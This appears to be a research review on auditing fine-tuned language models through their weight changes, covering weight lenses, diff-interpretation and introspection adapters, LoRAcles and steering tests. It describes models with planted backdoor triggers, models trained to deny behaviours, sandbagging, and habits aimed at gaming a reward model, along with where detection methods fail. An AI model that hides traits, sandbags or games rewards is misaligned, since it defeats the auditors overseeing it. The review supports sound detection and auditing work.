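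An audit can reveal a behaviour only if it appears in the conversations that set the ranges. Monitoring has the opposite requirement, because it can detect a trigger only if those conversations don't contain it.

Many of the summaries were uninformative, describing punctuation or sentences that broke off in the middle. Roughly half to two-thirds of each model's summaries contained the word "multilingual". But some topics were more common in some models' summaries than in others. Emoji came up in 26 of Qwen's summaries, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, came up in five of Qwen's, three of OLMo's and one of Llama's. Step-by-step answers came up more often for Llama and Qwen than for OLMo.

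Zhong and Raghunathan checked some of these findings against the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50 per cent of its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. On 30 competition maths problems, Qwen and Llama used the word "first" in at least 70 per cent of answers and OLMo in 30 per cent. The large differences in the findings therefore also appeared in the models' answers, but a small one did not. Llama used emoji much less than OLMo despite having one more emoji summary.

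OLMo's public fine-tuning data allowed a second check. GPT-4o-mini sorted a sample of 3,000 examples by topic:

| Topic | Share of OLMo's example answers | Summaries that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.74% | 15 |
| Marketing | 5.77% | 2 |
| Translation | 5.57% | 37 |
| Politics | 3.74% | 0 |
| Refusals | 1.13% | 16 |
| Poems | 0.97% | 3 |
| Midjourney | 0.13% | 3 |
| Emoji | 0.13% | 1 |
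| Chinese ideology | 0.10% | 0 |

The Midjourney result is impressive because the method picked up a topic that makes up about one in 800 examples. But politics, which was nearly 30 times as common, did not appear in any summary. Across the nine topics, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.45, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few topics.

Zhong and Raghunathan reply that training on a topic does not always change how a model behaves. For example, OLMo was trained on plenty of maths but solved only 8.5 per cent of a set of school maths problems. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the check hard to fail, because a mismatch with the data can be attributed to the data having no effect. Testing the model's behaviour is more convincing, and they recommend it too.

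### Does a large singular value mean an important change?

WeightWatch assumes that the terms of ΔW with the largest singular values contain the behaviour an auditor cares about. But a term's effect on the output depends on both its singular value and how far real inputs extend along its direction v. In the two-by-two example, the input (−5.6, 8.3) projects to 0.5 on v₁ and to 10 on v₂. The first term moves the output by 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the second by 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the term with the smaller singular value has five times the effect.

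The ranking was also an imperfect guide in the backdoor tests. The layer 4 direction that cleanly separated the triggered prompts was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so keeping only the top ten would have excluded it.

A more serious problem is that the strongest terms reflect whatever the training data contains most of. In Zhong and Raghunathan's fully fine-tuned models, half the training examples were answers to prompts with the full trigger. Backdoor examples made up 20 to 50 per cent of Petrowitsch and colleagues' training data. In a real model, a harmful trait might come from a tiny part of a large, otherwise ordinary fine-tuning set. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that the top directions would then mostly reflect the ordinary part, and they did not test shares below 20 per cent.

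They did test whether the directions are specific to the backdoor, by translating the output directions into vocabulary, much as the weight lens does, rather than monitoring conversations. For a LoRA model that complied with harmful requests after a trigger, the translations included words such as "unethical" and "illegal". But refusal words ranked just as high for a control model that had learned to refuse the same prompts with or without the trigger. The directions showed that fine-tuning had changed something about refusal, but not that a trigger could switch refusal off.

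The same thing happened on the input side. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked about 72,000 tokens by how closely their activations matched the input directions of the reading matrices. A trigger word ranked first or second in four of six models, but it also ranked high in the control models, which had been trained on text containing it without learning to misbehave.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning leave different structures

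Whether 20 directions are enough also depends on how the developer trained the model. With a rank-8 adapter, at most eight of the 20 have a singular value above zero, and the rest are arbitrary. After full fine-tuning, the change may be spread over hundreds of directions.

Effective rank measures this spread. It divides each singular value by their total, treats the resulting shares as probabilities, and raises e to the entropy of those probabilities. In the two-by-two example, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.50 and the effective rank is about 1.65, between one direction and two. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) measured effective rank for RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning gave weight changes with an effective rank above 400. An adapter's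 effective rank cannot exceed its LoRA rank and can be much lower. With a poorly chosen scaling factor, a rank-768 adapter stayed below 100.

They found another difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning by decomposing the whole fine-tuned matrix, W₀ + ΔW, instead of the change alone. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest singular vectors of the original matrix. LoRA often added new singular vectors, called intruder dimensions, whose cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below some threshold. This is possible even though the original vectors span the whole space, because a vector that mixes n perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of only 1/√n with each.

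Intruders appear because LoRA concentrates its update in a few directions. If we add a random direction to a matrix with more strength than the matrix's largest singular value, that direction becomes the new top singular vector. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts how strong an update must be for this to happen in real adapters, and its prediction was within a factor of two for 82.2 per cent of layers. In Llama 2 7B, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders at LoRA ranks up to 256. They found none at rank 2,048 after training on maths, where LoRA behaved like full fine-tuning.

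The size of these intruders had more to do with the side effects of fine-tuning than with the skill the model learned. Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest intruder in each matrix, multiplied its singular value by a factor λ, and changed nothing else. In a Llama model trained on maths with a rank-256 adapter, setting λ to 0.3 reduced accuracy on maths problems by only 0.1 per cent and undid a third of the damage fine-tuning had done to the model's predictions of general text. When they instead shrank the singular values of original vectors of similar strength in RoBERTa, the predictions got worse.

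The intruders may still matter to the skill. At rank 16, the same λ = 0.3 cut maths accuracy by 15 per cent, probably because a small adapter has fewer other directions to store the skill in. Shrinking a direction also leaves some of it in place, and that small remainder may be enough to preserve the skill. At rank 256, though, the size of a singular value was clearly a poor guide to its importance for the trained behaviour.

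Identifying an intruder requires comparing the fine-tuned matrix with the original. Zhong and Raghunathan tried WeightWatch on fine-tuned matrices without subtracting the base model's, and it detected triggers perfectly in some models and hardly better than chance in others.

### Making the change simple from the start

If a finished weight change is hard to split into parts, a developer can use optimisation to search for better parts, which is called parameter decomposition, or train a new change that has only a few parts. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, tried the second option with reasoning, which is a skill rather than a trait, but the approach could apply to either. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They trained one version with full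 fine-tuning and another with a rank-1 adapter on every attention and MLP matrix. Together, the adapters had less than 0.03 per cent as many parameters as the model.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
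| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The lowest of these shares is a rough figure, because AIME has only 30 problems and the two fine-tuned versions differed by three.

The model has 64 layers, each with four adapted matrices in the attention part and three in the MLP, which makes 448 adapted matrices. Each matrix's adapter contributes a single number, a · x, at each token, so the adapters' entire activity at a token is a list of 448 numbers.

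To interpret one of these numbers, Ward and colleagues recorded it over the whole training set and collected the 64 passages where it was largest. GPT-5-mini then wrote an explanation of at most ten words and judged whether all the passages fitted it. One number was large at the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. Another was large at single-letter variables in maths, and a third at the position numbers in the names of molecules. Ward and colleagues chose these examples because they were clear, but only 22 per cent of the 448 numbers had one clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary units in the base model's MLPs.

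They got better results from combinations of the numbers. They trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448, allowing 16 features to be active at a time, and it found about 2,000 usable features. GPT-5-mini judged 62 per cent of these to have one clear meaning, such as hesitation ("Hmm") or the formula for the volume of a sphere. GPT-5-mini both wrote and graded the explanations, so the percentages are more useful for comparing the two methods than for measuring how much anyone understands.

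These readings show only what each adapter responds to, which is a correlation. When Ward and colleagues switched off the attention adapters, the model still did better than before fine-tuning. When they switched off the MLP adapters, it did badly on all three tests and fell below the original model on one. The MLP adapters were essential as a group, but this does not confirm the explanation of any single adapter. Steering could have confirmed such an explanation, but the results were inconclusive. Steering had little visible effect until the researchers used more than 50 times the normal strength, and then the model kept backtracking and writing "Wait".

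The main obstacle for an auditor is that this approach requires training a new model. One who has the finished model but not its training data cannot do this. Even with the data, a rank-1 version might learn something different from the original. LoRA rank strongly affected which animal preferences student models acquired through subliminal learning, so a rank-1 version could lack the trait the auditor is looking for.

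## Can a hidden trait be named from the weights alone?

An auditor who has only the finished weights can test them against a list of words. Amjith and colleagues built a version of this test, called the weight lens, to examine their subliminal students. It scores each word by how strongly a model's LoRA update writes along that word's direction in the residual stream. It doesn't require the training data or running the fine-tuned model.

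### From an update to a ranked list

Amjith and colleagues first computed a direction for each candidate word. They ran the base model on four short phrases ending in the word, such as "This is a cat", and averaged the activations at the word's last token. They then subtracted the average for all the other candidates, which removes what the words have in common, and scaled the result to length 1.

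They then took the weight changes of the two writers in each layer, the matrices whose outputs go straight into the residual stream. They used nine layers in the later part of the model, which makes 18 matrices. If τ is the word's direction at the layer where a matrix writes, the word's score is

s(w) = Σ |τᵀΔW|²

where the sum runs over the 18 matrices. The product τᵀΔW is a row of numbers, one for each input of the matrix, and each number tells how far that input moves the output along τ. The word with the highest score is the lens's guess.

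A rank-1 update makes this easy to follow. Suppose the base model's average activation is (4, 5, 1) for "cat" and (1, 4, 5) for "purple", and the rest of a large pool of words averages (1, 1, 1). Subtracting gives (3, 4, 0) and (0, 3, 4). Both have length 5, so the two word directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Let the update be ΔW = ba, with the output direction b = (2, 1, 0) and the input row a = (1, 2, 2). Then τᵀΔW is (τ · b) a, and the score is

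s = (τ · b)² |a|²

The squared length of a is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. For "cat", τ · b is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the score is 4 × 9 = 36. For "purple", τ · b is 0.6, so the score is 0.36 × 9 = 3.24. The lens ranks "cat" first.

The pool has to contain more than these two words, because with only two, subtracting each from the other would give opposite directions, and squaring would make their scores equal. Squaring also means that b = (−2, −1, 0) would score the same. This is reasonable, because the output moves towards "cat" for inputs where a · x is positive and away from it where a · x is negative. A high score therefore means only that the update writes a lot along the cat direction, not that it makes the model talk about cats.

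For an update of higher rank, the score equals the sum of σ² (τ · u)² over all singular directions u of each matrix, so nobody has to decide how many directions to keep. The lens still gives most weight to terms with large singular values, whether or not real inputs trigger them.

Adding everything into one score also avoids a problem with reading the directions one by one. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) translated the top singular directions of each writer's update into vocabulary, for adapters trained on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. For every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first in at least one list. But a word's best rank is weak evidence when there are so many lists. The model has 28 layers with two matrices each, and each direction can be read with either sign, so reading even one direction per matrix gives 112 lists.

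### Thirty students and 12,688 words

The main test used 30 students of Qwen3-VL-8B, five for each of six traits: owl, cat, eagle, crimson, teal and purple. Each had a rank-8 adapter trained on 100,000 number sequences. The candidates were the 12,688 English dictionary words of at least three letters that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary.

The trait ranked first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. A random word has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the top ten. The six misses would hardly have misled an auditor, because "kitten" came first for the five cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. Amjith and colleagues then added 30 names of patterns and art styles to the list. The lens ranked the right name first for seven of eight students with such traits, including all five whose trait is a phrase, such as "stained glass".

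They also compared the lens with two simpler methods, using both the full word list and a list of 30 animals or 30 colours:

| Method | Trait first among 30 options | Trait in top ten of 12,688 words |
|---|---|---|
| Weight lens | 25 of 30 students | 30 of 30 students |
| Rise in answer probability over the base model | 5 | Not tested |
| Rise in answer probability over other students | 17 | Not tested |
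| Average activation shift | 23 | 0 |
| Average activation shift, compared with other students | 27 | 26 |
| Random rank-8 update | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| Student without a trait | 0 | 0 |
| Chance | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The answer-probability method involves prompting the student for its favourite animal or colour and measuring which answer became more likely in training. It does poorly because the probability of a related answer often rises more than that of the trait itself. "Hawk" gained more than "eagle" in the eagle students, and "scarlet" gained more than "crimson" in the crimson students.

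Projecting the average activation shift onto the same word directions works well for picking the trait from 30 options, but in the full list general words such as "awesome" come first. This is probably because every teacher was prompted to love something. The shifts those prompts produced had pairwise cosines of 0.88 to 0.98, so most of what a student copies is probably the same for all traits. Subtracting other students' shifts removes the shared part, but an auditor with a single suspicious model has no other students' shifts to subtract.

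The lens ranks some word first for every model, including one with no trait. To test whether it can tell the two cases apart, Amjith and colleagues trained ten neutral students on numbers from a teacher without a system prompt. For each student, they measured how many standard deviations each word's score lay above its average in the neutral students, and used the largest value to decide whether the student had a trait. All 54 students with one of the six traits scored higher than every neutral student. Ten neutral students are too few to measure the false alarm rate precisely, because zero false alarms out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26 per cent.

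The lens kept most of its accuracy at higher LoRA ranks. The trait was among the top ten words for all 12 students at rank 64 and for 10 of 12 at rank 256.

It also ranked the right colour first for 14 of the 15 colour students, although the colours had hardly shown up in generated pictures. The colours did affect what the students wrote about pictures. When a photo gradually turned into a student's animal or colour, 26 of the 30 students named their own trait earlier than students with other traits did.

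### Love and hate

The students so far had teachers whose trait was a love of something. Amjith and colleagues also tested 19 students whose teachers' trait was a hatred of owls, cats or crimson. The ordinary lens did not identify the trait in these students. The top words were negative, such as "coward" and "stressful", but the hated thing never reached the top ten, and its median rank was 1,033. In 19 matching students whose teachers' trait was a love, the loved thing was always in the top three.

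Two versions of the method that used all 36 layers and rescaled the matrices so that no single one dominated recovered part of the answer. One version ranked 90 candidates, made up of 30 names that each appeared alone, after a phrase such as "I love the", and after a phrase such as "I hate the". The student's exact phrase, for example "hate owl", ranked first for 11 of the 19 students of hating teachers and 12 of the 19 students of loving teachers. Squaring does not prevent this, because the base model represents "love owl" and "hate owl" along different directions rather than as opposite ends of one line.

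In the other version, Amjith and colleagues read out one word at a time. "Disgusting" ranked first for all 19 students whose teachers hated something and for none of the other students. They then removed the "disgusting" direction from every other word's direction, ranked the words again, and repeated this until they had 20 words. For ten of the 19 students, the list included the thing their teacher hated. None of the neutral students' lists contained "owl", "cat" or "crimson".

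A feeling that the lens finds in the weights may not appear in the model's answers. Students of the teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they love in 39 per cent of their answers, compared with 42 per cent for students of the teacher that loved cats and 8 per cent for the original model. The teacher's feeling did affect answers about crimson. Students named it as their favourite colour in 3 per cent of answers if the teacher hated it and in 65 per cent if the teacher loved it. An auditor who reads "disgusting" and "cat" from an update therefore still has to ask the model about cats to find out how it answers.

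### What the lens needs

A trait can be named only if the list contains its name. This is easy for animals and colours, but no single word means "flatters the user" or "secretly favours one country". Adding phrases to the list can cover some of these traits, but someone has to think of them first.

The trait was also unusually easy to identify in these students because their training data contained only numbers, so the trait was almost the only meaningful thing in the update. A model fine-tuned on a broad mix of conversations would have changed along the directions of many words, and a harmful trait might rank far below ordinary topics. The detection test has a similar weakness, because it needs neutral students trained on the same kind of data.

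All these results come from LoRA students of one model. Amjith and colleagues also found the shift in picture representations in all 18 students of Molmo2, another model for text and images. In addition, they fully fine-tuned two cat students. With these as text encoders, the generator drew cats 21.4 percentage points more often than with the original model, compared with 9.9 points for LoRA students. This seems to conflict with Nief and colleagues' view that subliminal learning is a LoRA artifact, although the two groups measured different things in different models. Since a fully fine-tuned model can also carry a hidden preference, it would be useful to know whether the lens works on such models.

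### Training a model to describe its own change

Some traits take a sentence to describe, so naming them requires a method that can produce sentences. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), which trains a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. Unlike the weight lens, DIT runs the fine-tuned model, but it doesn't need a prompt that brings out the trait.

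The experiment began with 4,760 fine-tuned versions of one model. Each had a rank-1 update that made it bring up its own assigned topic, but only if the prompt opened with a secret code. One version normally gave a plain answer to "Are LLMs smart?", but after "Your SEP code is 432123" it compared language models to basketball stars.

They then trained a single rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of these versions. For each one, they attached the adapter alongside the version's own update, asked "What topic were you trained on?" without the code, and adjusted only the adapter so that the right topic became more likely. Because the same adapter had to work with thousands of different updates, it could not simply memorise one answer. The test used the remaining 100 versions, whose topics it had not seen. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, with these averages for Qwen3-4B:

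| Method | Code at the start | Invisible character at the start | Invisible character at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for its topic | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Asking 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| DIT | 4.76 | 4.66 | 4.58 |

An investigator who knew the trigger code and put it before each of the 20 questions did about as well as DIT, so the adapter's main advantage is that it does not need the code.

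In a second test, each of 8,860 versions learned from 100 invented news stories that shared a headline, without seeing the headline. A new adapter then had to produce the headline. Its average score was 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B, and it did better than the method of asking a version to write a news story and summarising the result.

Every trigger in the main training set had the same form, so a critic of the method suspected that the adapter imitates that trigger, which activates the topic, and then names the topic. More varied triggers would have no common form to imitate. The two right-hand columns of the table give partial evidence against this explanation. The adapter was trained only on versions triggered by codes, but it did nearly as well on versions triggered by a zero-width space, which is invisible on screen. An adapter that only imitated the code should have failed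 on these. However, both kinds of version had one favourite topic behind one fixed string, so the test does not cover a trigger such as "the user is talking about elections".

The adapters did not generalise to a different kind of question. The one trained on topics averaged 1.25 on the news versions of Qwen3-4B, and the one trained on news averaged 1.22 on the topic versions. Goel and colleagues attribute this to small and uniform training sets. The adapters generalised better to different kinds of weight change. One trained only on rank-1 updates worked well on higher-rank LoRA updates and on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B, but less well on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B.

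DIT also could not name the triggers. When Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to report the three-digit code, it was wrong on all 100 test versions of each of five models. Random guessing would be right about once in 1,000 tries. They suggest that finding the code may be much harder than producing the topic, because it requires running the model's code detector backwards rather than just setting off the learned behaviour.

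### AuditBench and introspection adapters

AuditBench is a harder test because its models have been trained to deny whole behaviours, not just favourite topics. Its makers planted each behaviour in four ways, first training on either example conversations or synthetic documents, then applying one of two kinds of training against confession. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* explains that one kind uses only cleaned-up conversations, while the other also trains the model away from answers that resemble a confession. All 56 models are LoRA fine-tunes. Sheshadri and colleagues found that behaviours from synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those from example conversations, and that better training against confession made audits harder.

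In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues extended DIT to this kind of model. They trained 682 versions of Llama 3.3 70B in eight categories, including harmful role-play, rare quirks, backdoors and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They then trained one joint adapter that makes each version describe its own behaviour. A round of preference training followed, which rewarded accurate descriptions over plausible but wrong ones.

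An investigator agent with the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59 per cent of AuditBench runs. In the same comparison, the next best tool reached 53 per cent, and the best earlier tool that used the model's internals reached 44 per cent. The lead is small, and the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests did almost as well. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. When Shenoy and colleagues asked the models a fixed set of direct questions without an agent, 50 of the 56 models gave at least one correct description with the adapter.

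The adapter revealed some behaviours quite unlike those in its training data. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter revealed that seven of them no longer refused harmful requests, but not that the cipher was involved. Another model had 52 separate habits, all serving a hidden aim of scoring well with a reward model, a program that grades answers during training. The adapter revealed 16 of the habits but not the aim. It therefore missed what an auditor would most want to know, which was when the behaviour occurs in the first case and why it occurs in the second.

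A trained reader may also recognise the kind of example it saw in training, or guess from it, instead of reading the model it is given. Results from the introspection adapters support this objection. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-14B, an adapter trained on seven categories correctly described 64.4 per cent of new behaviours from those categories, but only about 10 per cent of those in AuditBench. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to the original model, which had no planted behaviour, it often reported behaviours from its training set.

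The adapter reported sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of answers on two models that did sandbag, and its false positive rate on AuditBench models was 15.8 per cent. A single report is therefore about twice as likely from a model that sandbags as from one that doesn't. If one model in 20 sandbagged, such a report would raise an auditor's estimate of the chance that a model sandbags from 5 per cent to about 10 per cent.

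The correct reports may not be guesses, even though the wrong ones are. Shenoy and colleagues found that even a rank-1 adapter, or a single steering vector, could get a model to describe its behaviour reasonably well. So few trained parameters could hardly store hundreds of descriptions, which suggests that the information is already in the fine-tuned model and the adapter mostly helps the model report it.

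### LoRAcles

*LoRAcles* describes a method that doesn't run the fine-tuned model. A language model, called a LoRAcle, takes the fine-tuned model's LoRA weights as input and answers questions about them. Its training uses many small adapters, each trained on a few web documents, so no behaviours have to be picked by hand. The LoRAcle learns to answer questions about those documents from the adapter alone.

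The project's dataset, also called *LoRAcles*, has about 27,600 such training sets, each with one to 22 documents. Some questions have a short topic as their answer, such as "Infrastructure repair and construction projects". Others require every fact and the tone, or a yes or no. The answer to all four yes-or-no examples at the start of the dataset is "yes". If the rest are similar, training on them would teach a reader to agree with whatever an auditor suspects.

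Raw adapter weights are an awkward input because different pairs of B and A can give the same update. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a singular value decomposition to convert every update into one standard form before predicting what the adapter does and how well it performs. LoRAcles also use singular directions.

*LoRAcle*, a reader built on Qwen3-Coder-30B, keeps 16 singular directions from each of seven matrices in each of the 48 layers, for a total of 7 × 48 × 16 = 5,376 vectors. It takes input directions from the matrices that read from the residual stream and output directions from those that write to it. The prompt contains one placeholder token for each vector, and LoRAcle adds the vector to the activation at that token near the start of the model. The reader then answers a question about the vectors much as it would about a text.

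This design allows a direct test for guessing, because the researchers can swap the weights and keep the question. They measured how well the reader predicted the right answers for 181 adapters that it had not seen in training:

| Vectors given to the reader | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| From the right adapter | 1.80 |
| Random | 2.49 |
| From a different adapter | 2.68 |

A reader that ignored the weights would have the same loss in every row. The difference of 0.69 between the first two rows means the right vectors made each token of the answer about twice as probable on average as random ones did. The wrong adapter's vectors gave a higher loss than random ones, so they must have pushed the reader towards a particular wrong answer. These results are good evidence that the reader uses the weights, but they don't show whether it can handle unfamiliar kinds of fine-tuning, because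 the 181 adapters came from the same process as the training adapters.

The test is worth repeating for every new reader, because an auditor who sees only fluent answers might never notice that they don't depend on the model being read. In *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, a version for an OLMo model, swapping the adapters made almost no difference to the answers at the usual injection strength. Doubling the strength restored the effect.

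*LoRAcles* claims the best results yet on AuditBench, but the project's individual readers vary a good deal. *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b* reports two scores for its reader. The first appears to count an AuditBench model as solved if any of several answers is right, and the second appears to be the average share of right answers. The scores were 42.9 and 11.3 per cent when the reader received 48 singular directions from each matrix, and fell to 32.1 and 9.2 per cent with 64. A reader that is right in about one answer in nine can still give an investigator useful leads, as long as the investigator can test them. These scores are not comparable with the 59 per cent for introspection adapters, which came from an agent working with a much larger model.

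*LoRAcles* also bears on the complaint about narrow triggers, because it reports the first "non-trivial performance" by any tool at naming semantic triggers, which depend on a prompt's meaning rather than a fixed string. A LoRAcle may have an advantage because it receives the input directions, which describe what sets off an update. A topic used as a trigger should lie along a direction that the base model already uses for that topic, whereas the code 432 has no such meaning. The reported result goes beyond what DIT achieved, but performance can be "non-trivial" even if most answers are wrong.

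LoRAcles can also describe some behaviours learned through full fine-tuning, although they are trained only on LoRA adapters. For a full fine-tune, the Qwen3-Coder version first reduces each matrix's weight change to its 16 strongest singular directions. This step may discard a weak trait because, as the RoBERTa measurements showed, a full fine-tune can spread its change over hundreds of directions. Even on small adapters, a LoRAcle sometimes describes an event correctly but attaches it to the wrong name. *LoRAcles* warns that these models are prone to hallucination and describe only the most prominent changes, which limits their use to narrow fine-tunes for now.

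## How do perturbations show what a direction encodes?

A LoRAcle's answer, or the top word from the weight lens, is a guess about what a direction does. Researchers test the guess by changing the model along that direction and checking whether the predicted trait changes too. No single test is conclusive, so they combine several.

### The tests in order

Suppose an auditor has a model that flatters its users, the base model it came from, and a direction that might explain the flattery. She can proceed as follows:

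1. Add the direction to the base model's activations and see whether it starts to flatter. This tests sufficiency.
2. Ablate the direction in the fine-tuned model and see whether the flattery stops. This tests necessity.
3. Instead of ablating, set the fine-tuned model's component along the direction to the base model's value on the same input.
4. Repeat the first test at several strengths, including the strength of the shift that fine-tuning produced.
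5. Repeat everything with random directions of the same length and with directions for other traits.

The earlier example shows how steps 2 and 3 differ. The base model's activation is (2, 1, 2), which projects to 2.8 on the unit vector (0.6, 0, 0.8). Suppose fine-tuning moves it to (3.2, 1.5, 3.6), which projects to 4.8. Ablation removes all 4.8 and leaves (0.32, 1.5, −0.24), although fine-tuning added only 2. Replacement subtracts only that 2 and leaves (2, 1.5, 2). The second entry is still shifted by 0.5, which may be the reason if the model still flatters.

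| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the direction produces the trait | The direction has no influence on the trait | The fine-tuned model may produce the trait in another way |
| Adding it does nothing | The direction is enough by itself at that layer and strength | It may work at another layer or together with other changes |
| Replacing the component removes the trait | The trait does not depend on the shift along this direction | The direction may carry something more general that the trait needs |
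| Replacing it leaves the trait intact | The trait depends entirely on this shift | The model may hold the same information along a second direction |
| Random directions do the same | The effect is specific to this direction | Any large disturbance may cause it |
| Another trait's direction does the same | The effect is specific to this trait | Both directions may share a component, such as enthusiasm |

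The strength of steering matters because a large enough push can produce behaviour that the fine-tuned model never shows. If flattery appears only when the push is ten times as large as the shift caused by fine-tuning, the direction can cause flattery but probably does not explain this model's flattery. Strong steering can also make a model say the expected word regardless of the question. Blank and colleagues found that a model steered too strongly towards an animal named that animal even when asked for its least favourite. In some of their tests, they therefore used only strengths at which the model did this on fewer than 10 per cent of such questions.

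### A worked case: the cat student

Blank and colleagues applied most of these tests to subliminal learning. They propose that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that a student trained on numbers the teacher generated learns a similar vector. They call this steering vector distillation.

They defined one vector for the teacher and one for the student. In both formulas, x is a request to continue a number sequence, h is the base model's activation and h′ is the student's:

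v_teacher = average of [h(cat prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average of [h′(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

The teacher is the base model with a different prompt, so the first vector measures the effect of the prompt and the second measures the effect of fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues took the activations at the marker that opens the model's answer. At regular intervals during training, they computed the cosine similarity between the student's shift so far and v_teacher, averaged over all layers. The similarity rose steadily during the first 1,000 steps, but not in the control students described earlier.

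Part of this similarity is unrelated to cats, because every vector comes from number prompts and every teacher's prompt expresses a strong attachment. To remove this shared part, the average over all traits was subtracted from each vector. Matching teacher and student vectors still had high cosines, while vectors for different traits, which serve as a wrong-trait control for the alignment measure, typically had cosines near zero.

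They also intervened on the models. Adding v_student to the base model produced the trait, and replacing the student's component along it removed over half of the trait behaviour. The replacement result is more informative, because the amounts added in the other test are hard to compare with the shift from fine-tuning. For Qwen, they added the layer 10 vector, scaled to 0.6 times its length, at all 28 layers. Additions to the residual stream accumulate, so the total could reach nearly 17 times the layer 10 shift. They chose layers and strengths separately for each experiment, and they do not describe replacing the component along a random or wrong-trait direction.

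The remaining behaviour suggests that the student learned more than one vector. Blank and colleagues wrote in one abstract that a single steering vector mediates subliminal learning, and in another that it "primarily" does. How much of the behaviour the vector accounts for also varies with the setting. When they fine-tuned the teacher instead of prompting it, removing v_student eliminated over 80 per cent of the preference, and adding v_student to the base model reproduced 58 per cent.

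They then tested the teacher's vector, v_teacher, by changing how the numbers were generated. In one version, they kept the teacher's cat prompt but ablated v_teacher while the teacher wrote the numbers. Students trained on these numbers acquired almost none of the preference for cats. In the other, they removed the prompt and steered the base model with v_teacher. Students trained on those numbers did acquire the preference. In a repeat with other LoRA settings, the students named cats about 20 times as often as the base model did.

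To measure how much of the cat prompt's effect v_teacher captures, Blank and colleagues also gave the base model the teacher's number sequences without the prompt. The loss was 0.727 per token. Adding half of v_teacher at the answer marker in every layer reduced the loss by 0.045, while restoring the prompt reduced it by 0.141. The vector therefore accounts for about a third of the prompt's effect on the numbers, at least at this position and strength.

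### Which traits transfer?

If the student learns the teacher's steering vector, a trait should transfer only when that vector can produce it. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals. For each, they measured how often the steered base model named the animal and how often a trained student did. In Qwen, the two rates had a correlation of 0.75. Steering never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and no student learned to prefer them. Peacocks were an apparent exception, because steering worked well but the student had not learned the preference after two passes through the data, though it had after ten.

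This makes possible a warning test that takes little compute. Before training any student, a developer who knows the teacher's prompt could steer with the corresponding vector. The test depends on knowing that prompt, so an auditor who has only the student could not run it.

Experiments with random vectors show that a student can copy a direction without acquiring a trait. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, with directions from a sparse autoencoder, and with mean differences for traits such as happiness and talking like a pirate. Each teacher wrote 100,000 number sequences. Every student's shift reached a cosine above 0.5 with its teacher's vector within 1,000 steps, even when the vector was random. But students showed a new trait only when the vector had clearly produced that trait in the teacher. Vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang had little effect on the behaviour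 of either teachers or students. A high cosine is therefore evidence that the student copied a direction, but a behavioural test is needed to show whether that direction encodes a trait.

These results also help explain how a model can pick up a preference for cats from training on numbers. Adding a cat vector makes a model talk about cats, but it also changes the model's number predictions in ways people can't interpret. Those changes remain after filtering removes any mention of cats. A student model that starts with the same weights can best reproduce the changes by learning the same vector, which then affects its answers about animals.

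A student with different weights should not learn the preference, because the vector would affect its number predictions differently. When teacher and student were both Qwen2.5-7B, students named cats in 67.7 per cent of answers, up from 2.0 per cent before training. When Qwen2.5 students of four other sizes were trained on the same kind of data, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

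### Low rank, the optimiser and the amount of data

Blank and colleagues' students acquired preferences only with low-rank training. In the steering experiments, full fine-tuning also moved students towards the vector, but more weakly and less consistently. Blank and colleagues concluded that the signal under full fine-tuning was usually too weak to affect a student's preferences.

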